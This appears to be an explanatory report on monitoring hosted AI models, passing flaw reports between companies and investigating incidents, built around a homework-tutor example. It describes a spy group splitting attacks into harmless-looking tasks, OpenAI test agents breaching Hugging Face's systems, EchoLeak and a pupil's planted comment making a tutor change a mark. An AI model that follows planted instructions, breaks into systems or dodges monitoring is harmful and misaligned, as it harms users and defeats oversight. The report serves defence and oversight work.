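Periodic log review covers exchanges that no filter flagged. The application provider has an advantage because it knows where each piece of text came from. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that applications record which documents they retrieve, who wrote them and when they last changed. If the same web page keeps turning up in the tutor's bad answers, someone may have hidden instructions for the model in it. The paper does not measure how much this monitoring would catch.

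Human investigators review cases last because their time costs the most. They can link several accounts to one person, ask the customer for an explanation, and judge whether a series of odd requests is an attack or a school project.

The table shows who can carry out each step for a hosted model.

| Step | Application provider | Host | Developer that is not the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time filter | Yes, on its own product | Yes, on every customer's calls | Only if the host runs the developer's filter |
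| Slower review of a flagged exchange | Yes, with the whole conversation | Yes, with the text of the calls | Only for exchanges the host passes on |
| Patterns across an account | Yes, for each end user | Yes, for each customer, and for each end user if the customer sends identifiers | Only with account records from the host |
| Periodic log review | Yes, including tool actions | Yes, for as long as it keeps logs | Only with logs from the host |
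| Human investigation | Yes, within its own product | Yes, across customers | Only with the host's help |

If an application provider runs an open-weight model itself, nobody can compare its traffic with other customers'.

### Why most alarms are false

Misconduct is rare compared with ordinary use, so even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a host handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, 100 of which break its rules. Its filter catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless conversations. These figures are invented, but a filter with those rates would be a good one.

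The filter catches 95 of the 100 violations. It also flags 0.5% of the other 999,900 conversations, which comes to about 5,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in fifty is a real violation. Checking a day's alarms at five minutes each would take a person about 425 hours.

A second reviewer, either a person or a slower model, can then check the flagged conversations. If it catches 90% of the violations it sees and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless conversations, it will confirm about 86 of the 95 real violations and about 100 of the 5,000 false alarms. Nearly half of the remaining alarms will be real, and a person could check them all in under 16 hours. But the two steps together miss 14 or 15 violations a day, compared with five for the filter alone.

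| Method | Real violations flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 95 | About 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Filter and an independent second reviewer | About 86 | About 100 | 46% |
| Filter and a reviewer that confirms 20% of its false alarms | About 86 | About 1,000 | 8% |

The middle row assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, so a harmless conversation that fooled the filter is no more likely than any other to fool the reviewer. This is often untrue. If a pupil making a safety poster asks which cleaning products produce toxic gas, the question may mislead both checks because it resembles a dangerous request. In the last row, the reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of the filter's false alarms instead of 2%, and most of the benefit disappears. A reviewer that also sees the rest of the conversation or the account's history is less likely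 to repeat the filter's mistakes.

Account history helps because random false alarms rarely flag the same person several times. Suppose the million conversations come from 100,000 end users who have ten each, and the host investigates anyone with at least three flags. If false alarms are random, only one or two innocent people a day will reach that threshold. Someone who breaks the rules in three of their ten conversations will reach it about 86% of the time. But false alarms are not entirely random. A chemistry teacher who asks about hazardous reactions every day will collect flags much faster than other innocent users.

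A company also has trouble finding out what its filter misses. In the example, the roughly 995,000 unflagged conversations each day include five violations. If staff read 10,000 of those conversations at random, they would have about a 5% chance of finding even one violation. Companies therefore have to estimate the miss rate with test cases they write themselves, which may not resemble what real offenders do.

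The right response to a flag depends on how likely the flag is to be correct. Refusing one harmless conversation in 200 may be acceptable if the system also blocks most violations immediately. But suspending accounts after a single flag would punish about fifty innocent people for each guilty one.

### Telling one end user from a whole application

A host that sees forty flagged requests from a tutoring firm needs to know whether they came from one pupil or many. It can tell if the firm's application attaches an end-user identifier to each request, which is a code that stays the same for the same person.

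OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* advises application providers to hash each end user's username or email address, turning it into a scrambled string that does not directly reveal the original. If the user has not logged in, the application can send a code for the session instead. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies that accept such codes.

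If all forty flagged requests carry the same identifier, one pupil is probably responsible. If they carry thirty-five identifiers from a dozen schools, probably either the tutor has a flaw or a trick is spreading among pupils. If forty new identifiers appear within an hour, one person could be opening new accounts, and the tutor firm is better placed than the host to check.

The identifier also affects who loses access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers models that OpenAI rates as posing high or critical cybersecurity risk. When suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the customer's whole organisation if the application sends no identifiers. If the application does send identifiers, OpenAI may cut off only the end user concerned, after human review and warnings. OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes requests from many applications to many models, also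 warns that without identifiers one end user's violation can affect a customer's whole account.

Identifiers have several weaknesses. OpenAI recommends them but does not require them, and an application has to send the same code separately to each of OpenAI's interfaces. A blocked pupil can return with a new email address unless the tutor firm prevents it. A dishonest application provider could invent identifiers to make its own misconduct look like the work of many separate end users.

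Mistakes can also be hard to reverse. When OpenAI is highly confident that an end user has broken its rules, it blocks that user's identifier from its models, and it says it cannot currently unblock individual identifiers. Many alarms are false when violations are rare, so a permanent block needs much stronger evidence than a single flag.

### The GTG-1002 investigation

Some misconduct shows up only when investigators look at many requests together. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used the company's Claude models to help break into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The group divided its work into small tasks that could each pass for legitimate security work.

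Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 but did not yet know what it was. Its Threat Intelligence team, which investigates misuse, spent about ten days establishing the extent of the operation. During that time, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published its account on 13 November.

The group had targeted about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases, so detection limited the campaign but did not prevent all the harm. The timeline starts when Anthropic noticed the activity, so it does not show how long the group had already been active. Anthropic is also the main source for this account, and companies are more likely to report campaigns they caught than ones they missed.

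Anthropic had an unusually good view of this campaign because it developed the model and could examine activity on the accounts. If the group had spread its tasks across several hosts, each host would have seen only some of the tasks.

### What zero data retention and cloud hosting hide

A company can find a pattern across many requests only if it keeps a record of them. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have zero data retention, which means OpenAI does not keep their prompts or replies after processing a request. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want this because a copy held by another company could leak.

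Filters still work under zero data retention because they check each request as it arrives. But OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for these customers examine each interaction separately. This would make it hard to detect a campaign like GTG-1002's, in which individual requests could look harmless. Investigators who learn of a problem a week later also have no record of the interactions to review.

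Cloud hosting can hide even more from the developer, though a contract can change this. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring at least 30 days of data retention for two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule applied on every platform that offered them, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. Anthropic explained that some misuse can be detected only across many requests.

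Customers with strict privacy duties then had to choose between those models and zero data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's announcement in August that it would keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models. Both companies have since proposed systems that look for patterns while leaving the data under the customer's control.

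With OpenAI's Private Safety Processing system, the customer's prompts and replies stay on the customer's own servers, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across related exchanges and sends OpenAI the type and severity of any suspected misuse. OpenAI's staff cannot read the underlying text, even after an alert. The one exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report such material.

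Anthropic followed in September with a similar plan, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The monitoring data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic intends to offer equivalent controls to customers who buy through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Until it was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, although it had called retained history necessary three months earlier.

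Both systems move part of the human investigation to the customer. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reports that under Anthropic's plan, the customer's own staff should review alerts. This works if the culprit is an employee or an end user whom the customer wants to catch, but it works badly if the customer is misusing the model, because the suspect then controls the evidence. A small application provider like the tutor firm may also have nobody who can judge some alerts, such as one about a biological weapon.

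Comparing customers also becomes harder. If forty customers trigger the same kind of alert, OpenAI can count the alerts, but its staff can't read the prompts to see whether the same trick caused them all. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for how much misuse the system catches, so customers and outsiders can't yet tell how much of its ability to detect misuse OpenAI has kept.

A developer can also study the conversations it holds without having staff read them. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in 2024. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and staff see descriptions of the groups. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation had broken the company's rules.

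This kind of analysis is good at finding common patterns nobody thought to look for. For example, it could show the tutor's host that many children were asking about self-harm. It is weaker at finding a lone offender, because Clio discards very small groups to protect privacy. It also can't work on text the developer never receives or keeps. Removing names doesn't guarantee privacy either. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data.

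### Problems that people report first

Automated monitoring also misses many ordinary faults. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024 to compare hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative AI services with the same number from other cloud services. An incident in this study is any fault serious enough to enter Microsoft's tracking system, whether or not it harmed anyone.

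People, such as engineers and customers, were first to report 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services. The AI services also had less varied monitoring, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with about 74 for the other services.

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. Those tools are good at detecting that a server has stopped responding or that too many requests are failing. But a model returns a bad answer without an error message, so the person reading it is often the first to notice.

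In a closer study of high-severity incidents, faults in content filters accounted for 3.8% of cases. Some filters let harmful text through, while others blocked legitimate requests. A company that counts only its filter's alerts could mistake a broken filter for a lack of harmful text.

About 11% of the alarms from Microsoft's AI monitors were false, compared with 3.8% for its other services. Both rates are much lower than the 98% in the worked example, which involves a different task. Service faults are fairly common, and a monitor can detect them from a clear number, such as how many requests fail. A misuse filter has to interpret language to find something very rare.

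The study covers one company, its data end in early 2024, and most of the incidents were outages, slow responses or failed installations. Its 38.3% figure therefore cannot be taken as the share of misuse that people find. People may find less, because an end user who obtains forbidden instructions has no reason to complain. They may be better at noticing harm to themselves or their children, so a complaint button in the tutor and an address for outside researchers belong in any monitoring plan.

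### What developers disclose about their monitoring

Outsiders know little about how well monitoring detects misconduct after release. In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues published a survey of the safety frameworks of eleven developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They checked which practices each framework explicitly described. Seven frameworks described monitoring users, and six gave a clear account of monitoring outputs. Only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's were credited with downstream attribution, a way to trace what happens after a model or its output leaves the developer.

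Even those two marks seem to stand for different things. The survey's summary for NVIDIA mentions watermarks, hidden signals in a model's output that help others identify its source. For Microsoft, it mentions a tool that customers can use to monitor their own applications. A watermark might show that one of NVIDIA's models produced a harmful text, but not which application or end user was behind it.

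Sidhu and colleagues make clear that the survey also covers only what developers put in their public frameworks. OpenAI received no mark for downstream attribution, although its technical documentation explains how to identify individual end users. Anthropic received no mark for monitoring users, although its investigators traced GTG-1002 to particular accounts. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a developer lacks the practice. Marks also prove little about quality, since a developer can describe a monitoring system that rarely catches anything.

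*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also found little disclosure. It scored 13 companies on how much they reveal about their models. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, although the questions and the set of companies had changed. Companies disclosed especially little about how people use the models after release and with what effects. An application provider that wants to know how often its host's filter misses something will usually have to ask for the figure in its contract or test the filter itself.

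## Passing reports between companies

A complaint button in the homework tutor sends complaints only to the company that runs the tutor. If the problem is in the model, someone has to tell the model's developer, who then has to warn other companies whose applications use it.

Suppose a researcher finds that the tutor will explain how to make a toxic gas if the request mentions a safety poster. She writes to the tutor firm, which tries the same words and gets the same answer. The firm can block such requests in its own product that day. It then sends the report to the host with the time of the call and any identifier the two companies share. The host looks up the call and adds the model version and its own filters' decisions to the report. With these details, the developer can try to repeat the failure and check which other versions have the same problem.

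The developer then warns its direct customers, hosts pass the warning on to theirs, and a public notice alerts companies that run downloaded weights. Every application provider then has to test its own product, because a stricter prompt or filter may already block the answer.

### Where reports stall

The researcher may find that a company has no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no such channel. The share was 8% among companies that supply models and 68% among those that sell data science and machine-learning platforms. The sample came from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, so it probably leaves out companies as small as the tutor firm.

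Reporting channels can be hard to find. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about existing channels, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Developers often had two or three email addresses for different kinds of report.

Confidentiality can delay a report from the tutor firm. Its application prompt may be a trade secret, and the conversation may contain a child's personal details. The firm can often leave both out by sending only the shortest request that still produces the bad answer. If the failure appears only with the full prompt, the firm has to share the prompt under a confidentiality agreement or look for the cause on its own. Some evidence is illegal to send. Possessing sexual images of children can be a crime even for someone trying to report them,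 and Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems gave any guidance on this.

Many reports also lack details that developers need. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version, how the user accessed it, and the user's location, because laws vary by place. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or provide an open text box. A report about "Claude" could concern any of several models, used on Anthropic's website or in another company's product.

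Even when testing the right version, the developer may not reproduce the failure, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the dangerous answer appears in 5% of attempts, a developer that tries ten times has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing it. The developer might then close the report, although 10,000 pupils asking the same question would receive about 500 dangerous answers. A useful report therefore includes the number of attempts and the number of failures.

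Fear of legal trouble can discourage both researchers and companies from reporting flaws. A developer's terms may forbid the testing that uncovered a flaw, so a researcher who reports it risks a lawsuit or a banned account. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause, which offers legal protection to researchers who follow the rules, in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. For a company, a written warning is evidence that it knew about a fault. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that information sharing suffers when participants fear liability, penalties or a loss of competitive advantage.

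### Coordinated disclosure when models share a flaw

Software companies handle such reports through an established process called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows an agreed period, often 45 or 90 days, for it to prepare a fix. They then publish the details so that users know to update. If the flaw affects several makers, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them and help them agree on a publication date.

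Passing reports between companies is harder with AI models because one trick may work on many of them. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of characters that also got past the safety training of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. A researcher who finds such a trick may not know which other models it affects, and testing them all could break several companies' terms of service. Companies may also ignore her report. According to Piao and colleagues, Nicholas Boucher and colleagues told several companies that a single invisible character could disrupt their language models. Boucher's team received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

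Shared flaws also make it hard to choose a publication date. If five developers have the same flaw, the first to publish can show attackers how to exploit the other four models. Waiting for the slowest developer to fix it leaves everyone's users exposed for longer. For open-weight models, no date is entirely safe, because some people will keep running old copies.

A warning sent to thousands of application providers would probably leak. A developer could first send customers a protective measure, such as an extra line for the application prompt, and withhold the working example until most had installed the measure. The tutor firm would be protected sooner but would have to trust a measure it could not properly test.

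### The 2025 proposal and its adoption

In 2025, Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel and colleagues proposed a reporting system for AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes its three parts:

- a standard report form, with rules requiring researchers to avoid harming users, protect privacy and report responsibly;
- legal and technical protection against lawsuits and account bans for researchers who act in good faith;
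- a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would publish known flaws and what developers had done about them.

The form would help developers reproduce a flaw and decide how urgent it is. The centre would save the researcher from working out whom to contact. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a centre could use tags to route reports to subscribers. In its example, Meta subscribes to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency subscribes to reports about cybersecurity. The tutor firm could subscribe to reports about the model it uses and receive warnings even if the developer didn't know the firm existed. But the centre would have to check who was subscribing, because attackers could sign up too.

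Work on the reporting form has progressed furthest. FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026, has only six required fields and sends one report to as many recipients as the reporter chooses, including developers, security agencies and incident databases. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports this way. The system connects existing bodies instead of creating a new centre. By default it stores no reports, which reduces the risk of someone stealing a collection of reports about unfixed flaws.

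FLARE-AI mainly improves how reports reach the developer. It leaves support for flaws that spread through AI supply chains to future work, so a report about a model would not automatically reach the tutor firm. Prototypes have been tested with security researchers, but the system's effect on the number of reports and the speed of fixes has not yet been measured.

Voluntary commitments have expanded legal protection for researchers. In January, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs reporting programmes for other firms, introduced a safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt its terms agree not to sue good-faith researchers and to support them if someone else does. The safe harbour builds on a similar commitment for software. CyberScoop notes that the US Justice Department had already said it would not seek charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research.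 But HackerOne's safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). If the tutor firm adopted it, a researcher testing the tutor would still need permission from the company whose model answers her prompts.

### Bug bounties for model behaviour

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. About 40% of the companies that Piao and colleagues studied ran one, but these programmes were much more likely to cover familiar security failures than bad answers. The companies' policies mentioned unauthorised access to data nine times and made it eligible every time. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, were eligible in only 3 of 11 mentions. Harmful or insecure output was eligible in 10 of 22, and hallucinations in 1 of 7.

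Companies gave practical reasons for these exclusions. Google argued in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent fully. This is partly reasonable, because a company could otherwise end up paying repeatedly for rewordings of the same weakness. But the argument about the user's own session is weak for the tutor, whose users are children, because a jailbreak confined to one session can still endanger the child using it.

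Some developers have widened their programmes. Piao and colleagues classed nine companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, as active supporters of AI reports, though these companies still exclude some kinds of flaw. OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that are not ordinary security vulnerabilities. It accepts cases in which planted text makes an agent leak a user's data or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time. It also considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy.

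OpenAI's public programme still excludes general jailbreaks, although the company occasionally runs private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk. The public programme also excludes jailbreaks that produce information anyone can easily find with a search engine. The tutor's toxic-gas answer might fall under that exclusion, even though the main problem is that a product for children gave it. The tutor firm therefore needs its own channel for such reports, and a developer needs one that accepts reports whether or not the finder qualifies for a reward.

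### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The largest developers also have a private arrangement among themselves. In March 2025, the Forum's member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks from advanced models. The pilot is limited to the Forum's six members and covers three categories of information:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks; training data that an attacker has tampered with |
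| Threats | Groups trying to gain access to models or manipulate them; their methods |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological or chemical weapons; cyberattacks; autonomous action by models |

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, such as detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. These limits, together with legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, are meant to let rivals speak openly.

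The Forum argues that a narrow scope makes sharing more useful because specialists receive information they can act on, without searching through reports that lack context or have little to do with their work. Companies are then more likely to keep taking part. The Forum says the first year led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but its brief does not describe any.

Outsiders have little basis for judging this claim. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found that the details of how the agreement worked and how companies used it were unclear. The Forum's 2026 brief has since set out the permitted uses, but not how much information the members exchange or how quickly they act on it.

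A stronger objection is that the pilot includes no independent application providers, and its nine permitted uses do not include warning customers. A member could still protect the tutor by improving a filter on the model it hosts, without explaining why. But that would not protect a company running downloaded weights, and the tutor firm would not know to check earlier conversations for harm.

The exchange also covers a narrow range of subjects. It clearly covers a method for extracting instructions for a nerve agent, but probably not a toy that talks to children about sex. The Forum says other channels can handle more general AI problems, but for application providers, reports often stall in those channels. Keeping weapons-related information among a few companies is sensible, but ordinary product harms need a wider exchange that includes the firms closest to users. The Forum plans to bring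 in other developers of advanced models and is exploring cooperation with governments, but its brief does not mention adding application providers.

### Complaints about a model developer in the EU

An application provider in the EU can also complain to the European Commission if a developer withholds information that the law requires it to share. Article 89(2) of the AI Act gives this right to "downstream providers", companies that build AI systems on someone else's general-purpose model. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how to file a complaint.

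The complaint must concern a developer's duties under Articles 53 to 55. These include giving downstream providers documentation about the model and, for models that pose systemic risk, assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The tutor firm could complain that a developer had failed to keep its documentation up to date. It could complain about a dangerous answer from the model only if the answer pointed to a breach of one of these duties.

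In its complaint, the firm has to explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider. The EU AI Act's *Article 89* also requires it to name a contact at the developer, describe the facts and identify the rule it believes the developer broke. The firm emails a signed form, in any official EU language, and can attach evidence. It should not use the European Commission's general *AI Act complaints tool*, which excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55.

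The Commission treats complaints as confidential but does not accept anonymous ones. This may discourage small firms from complaining about a developer they depend on, since the facts alone could identify them. The Commission has a separate tool for anonymous reports from eligible individuals who work with AI companies and know of a possible violation.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. One industry executive interviewed for the article expected orders to correct problems to be more common than large fines in the first year. An order or a fine could push a developer to improve its documentation, but is unlikely to come soon enough to help with a fault that is harming pupils now, so the tutor firm would still have to contact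 the developer directly.

### Detection before attribution in the Hugging Face breach

All these channels depend on the person reporting a problem knowing which company to contact. Hugging Face noticed and disclosed its July 2026 breach before anyone had identified whose AI agents were responsible.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents that OpenAI is testing compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
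| 16 | Hugging Face, having detected and stopped the intrusion, discloses it publicly |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | OpenAI's own monitoring detects suspicious activity by its agents, with no known link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence of a link and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly identifies its models as the source |

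Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but said the company did not know which model was used. Hugging Face therefore could not report the intrusion to the model's developer. The company ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

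OpenAI was in contact with Hugging Face on 17 July, but it was asking as a possible victim. It linked its agents to the breach three days later, when its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the breach and that its own investigation had found traces of OpenAI's systems. When OpenAI (2026) named its models the next day, it acknowledged that Hugging Face had begun containing the attack before the two companies' teams connected.

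The Forum's agreement would not have given Hugging Face a direct way to get the answer, because Hugging Face was not part of the pilot. Its public disclosure gave every developer a reason to check its own systems, but according to OpenAI's report, the investigation that found the link began with the alert on 19 July, not the disclosure. A developer that reads about an attack by an unidentified AI agent should search its own test logs as well as check whether its data is safe.

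## Finding which layer caused an incident

Once the companies know whose system was involved, they have to find out what went wrong inside it. If the homework tutor tells a pupil how to make a toxic gas, the cause could be the model, the application prompt, a filter, a tool or the servers that run the model. The investigation works best if the companies first preserve the evidence, then establish the timeline, decide how serious the incident is, reproduce it, and finally change one layer at a time.

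Suppose the tutor firm rewrites its application prompt on Monday so that the tutor answers questions directly instead of giving hints. On Thursday the firm switches to a new model version. On Saturday the tutor gives a pupil making a safety poster instructions for producing the gas, and a parent complains the next day. Either change could have caused the incident, as could anything the host changed that week without telling its customers.

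### Preserving the evidence

Evidence can be lost when logs expire, or when an engineer clears the tutor's conversation memory to stop the harm and also erases the input the model was responding to. CoSAI's incident response framework therefore advises responders to copy evidence before containing an incident and to record each containment step. The tutor firm shouldn't leave a dangerous feature running while it makes copies, but it can prepare a script that saves the prompt, settings and recent logs within a minute.

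For a hosted model, the useful records are spread across the companies:

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings, such as how much randomness the model uses | Host; application provider if it logs them | Whether the model or its settings changed |
| Application prompt, earlier messages and the end user's message | Application provider; host while it keeps logs | What the application sent to the model |
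| Instructions that the host or developer adds | The company that adds them | Whether hidden instructions played a part |
| Raw reply and any record of the model's reasoning | Host or developer; application provider for whatever it receives | What the model produced before filtering |
| Filter decisions | Whichever company runs the filter | Whether a filter failed or never ran |
| Tool calls, results and errors | Application provider; host for tools it runs | Whether a tool returned bad information or had an unexpected effect |
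| Changes to prompts, filters, tools and servers | Each company for its own layer | What changed before the incident |

CoSAI stresses saving the raw reply, because a model's answers vary and a later test may not recreate it.

The full set of instructions can be the hardest record to assemble. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, point out that developers and application providers can each add instructions without seeing the others', so there may be no company that knows everything the model received. Investigators should also save the text in its original order and position, because in the paper's tests of six commercial models, descriptions of demographic groups were more biased when information about the audience was in the system prompt (standing instructions that take priority over the user's) than when it was in the user's message.

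Investigators may have little time before the logs they need are deleted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an incident needs investigation. It cites Anthropic, which at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it had detected a violation. If a parent complains five weeks after a conversation, a host with that policy may no longer have the logs unless it flagged the conversation. The tutor firm's first message to the host should therefore ask it to keep the relevant logs.

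### Establishing the timeline

The incident timeline should record when each change reached users, which may be days after someone approved it. A company may release a new prompt or model to only some users first, so two users can get different versions on the same afternoon. Logs may also give different dates for the same change, since 11 p.m. in California is already the next day in Coordinated Universal Time.

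*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes building this timeline as events happen. The audit trail records, in chronological order, technical events, such as a new prompt or a triggered filter, and human decisions, such as who approved a release and on what conditions. In one example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators could look up which model and prompt were in use that day and who had authorised them, instead of piecing this together from emails and configuration files.

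Each entry in the trail includes a hash, a short code that software calculates from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone edits an old entry, the codes no longer match. A company that controls the whole log could still edit an entry and recalculate every later code, so Ojewale and colleagues suggest strengthening the log with digital signatures or timestamps from an outside service.

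Companies could link their trails without giving each other access to their logs. The host could give the tutor firm a signed reference to an entry in its log, along with harmless details such as the model version. An auditor could later check the reference.

Ojewale and colleagues have built a small working version, but they acknowledge that a trail shows the order of events, not their causes. For the tutor, it would confirm that the new prompt and the new model were both in place before Saturday, but finding out which of them mattered would take an experiment.

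### Deciding how serious the incident is

Severity determines how many people investigate and how quickly. CoSAI suggests considering how much harm an incident does, how far it spreads and whether it raises regulatory problems. But Sidhu and colleagues found no standard classification for AI incidents, so a host could treat as routine what the tutor firm considers an emergency. The two companies can avoid this by agreeing on a scale beforehand. This one is an original example:

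| Level | Test | Example from the tutor | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious injury has occurred or could occur at any moment | Instructions for making a toxic gas | Both companies start work immediately |
| 2 | Serious harm is plausible but less immediate | One pupil can read another's private conversations | Both companies start work the same day |
| 3 | Harm is limited and easy to reverse | Wrong algebra answers in one class | The company responsible for the suspected layer investigates within a week |
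| 4 | The fault is a nuisance | Stray symbols in a reply | The company investigates during routine maintenance |

The first severity ranking should reflect the worst outcome that is reasonably likely, because nobody yet knows how many pupils received the answer. The companies can lower it later. A high ranking may also justify wider access to evidence. Ezell and colleagues argue that severe incidents can warrant letting investigators examine software and model internals that companies normally keep secret.

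### Listing possible causes

Before testing anything, investigators need a list of possible causes. Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for building one when the incident involves an agent, drawing on methods from fields such as aviation. They divide causes into three groups:

- System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, training methods, the system prompt and scaffolding, which is the code that connects a model to its users and tools.
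- Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent carries out the task. It may overlook information, misunderstand it, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one badly. The term does not imply a human-like mind.

Suppose the tutor can edit school records and raises a pupil's mark from 58 to 85. The pupil had typed "change this to 85" in a comment box, which is a contextual factor. The tutor's scaffolding passed the comment to the model without identifying its author, which is a system factor. The model treated the comment as the teacher's instruction, which is an error of understanding. The model's error led most directly to the wrong mark, but it depended on the other two factors. The tutor firm can test each of those factors by removing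 the comment or labelling it with its author.

Public information rarely allows such a complete explanation. Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot, that let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They conclude that the scaffolding caught neither the instructions nor the leak. But outsiders can't tell whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Logs of the model's reasoning might show which happened, though such logs don't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

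The paper analyses only EchoLeak at length, so it is unclear how well the framework would work with full records. The framework's categories also don't distinguish between companies. A fault in the developer's training and a fault in the tutor firm's prompt are both system factors, so the companies still have to test their layers separately.

### Replaying the event

The tutor firm can test its two suspected causes by replaying the event, which means sending the saved input again. It runs each of the four combinations of old or new prompt and old or new model 200 times, keeping everything else the same. The table uses invented figures to show how often the tutor gives the dangerous answer with each combination.

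| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 2 of 200 (1%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| New prompt | 4 of 200 (2%) | 48 of 200 (24%) |

The new prompt alone adds one percentage point to the original setup's failure rate, and the new model alone adds two. Together, they fail 24% of the time, compared with about 4% if the two effects added up. The extra 20 points come from an interaction, an effect that appears only when both changes are present. Perhaps the new model follows instructions more literally, so the instruction to "answer directly" outweighs its training to be cautious.

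The three low rates are too close to rank. If the true rate were 2%, a batch of 200 replays would usually produce between one and eight failures. Chance could therefore explain counts of two, four and six, but it could not plausibly explain a count of 48.

Both companies can test their own changes carefully and still miss a dangerous interaction between the two. The tutor firm may have tried its new prompt only on the old model, and the developer could not have tried the new model with a prompt it had never seen. Undoing either change would remove most of the failures, but that doesn't settle which one to undo or who is legally liable for the harm.

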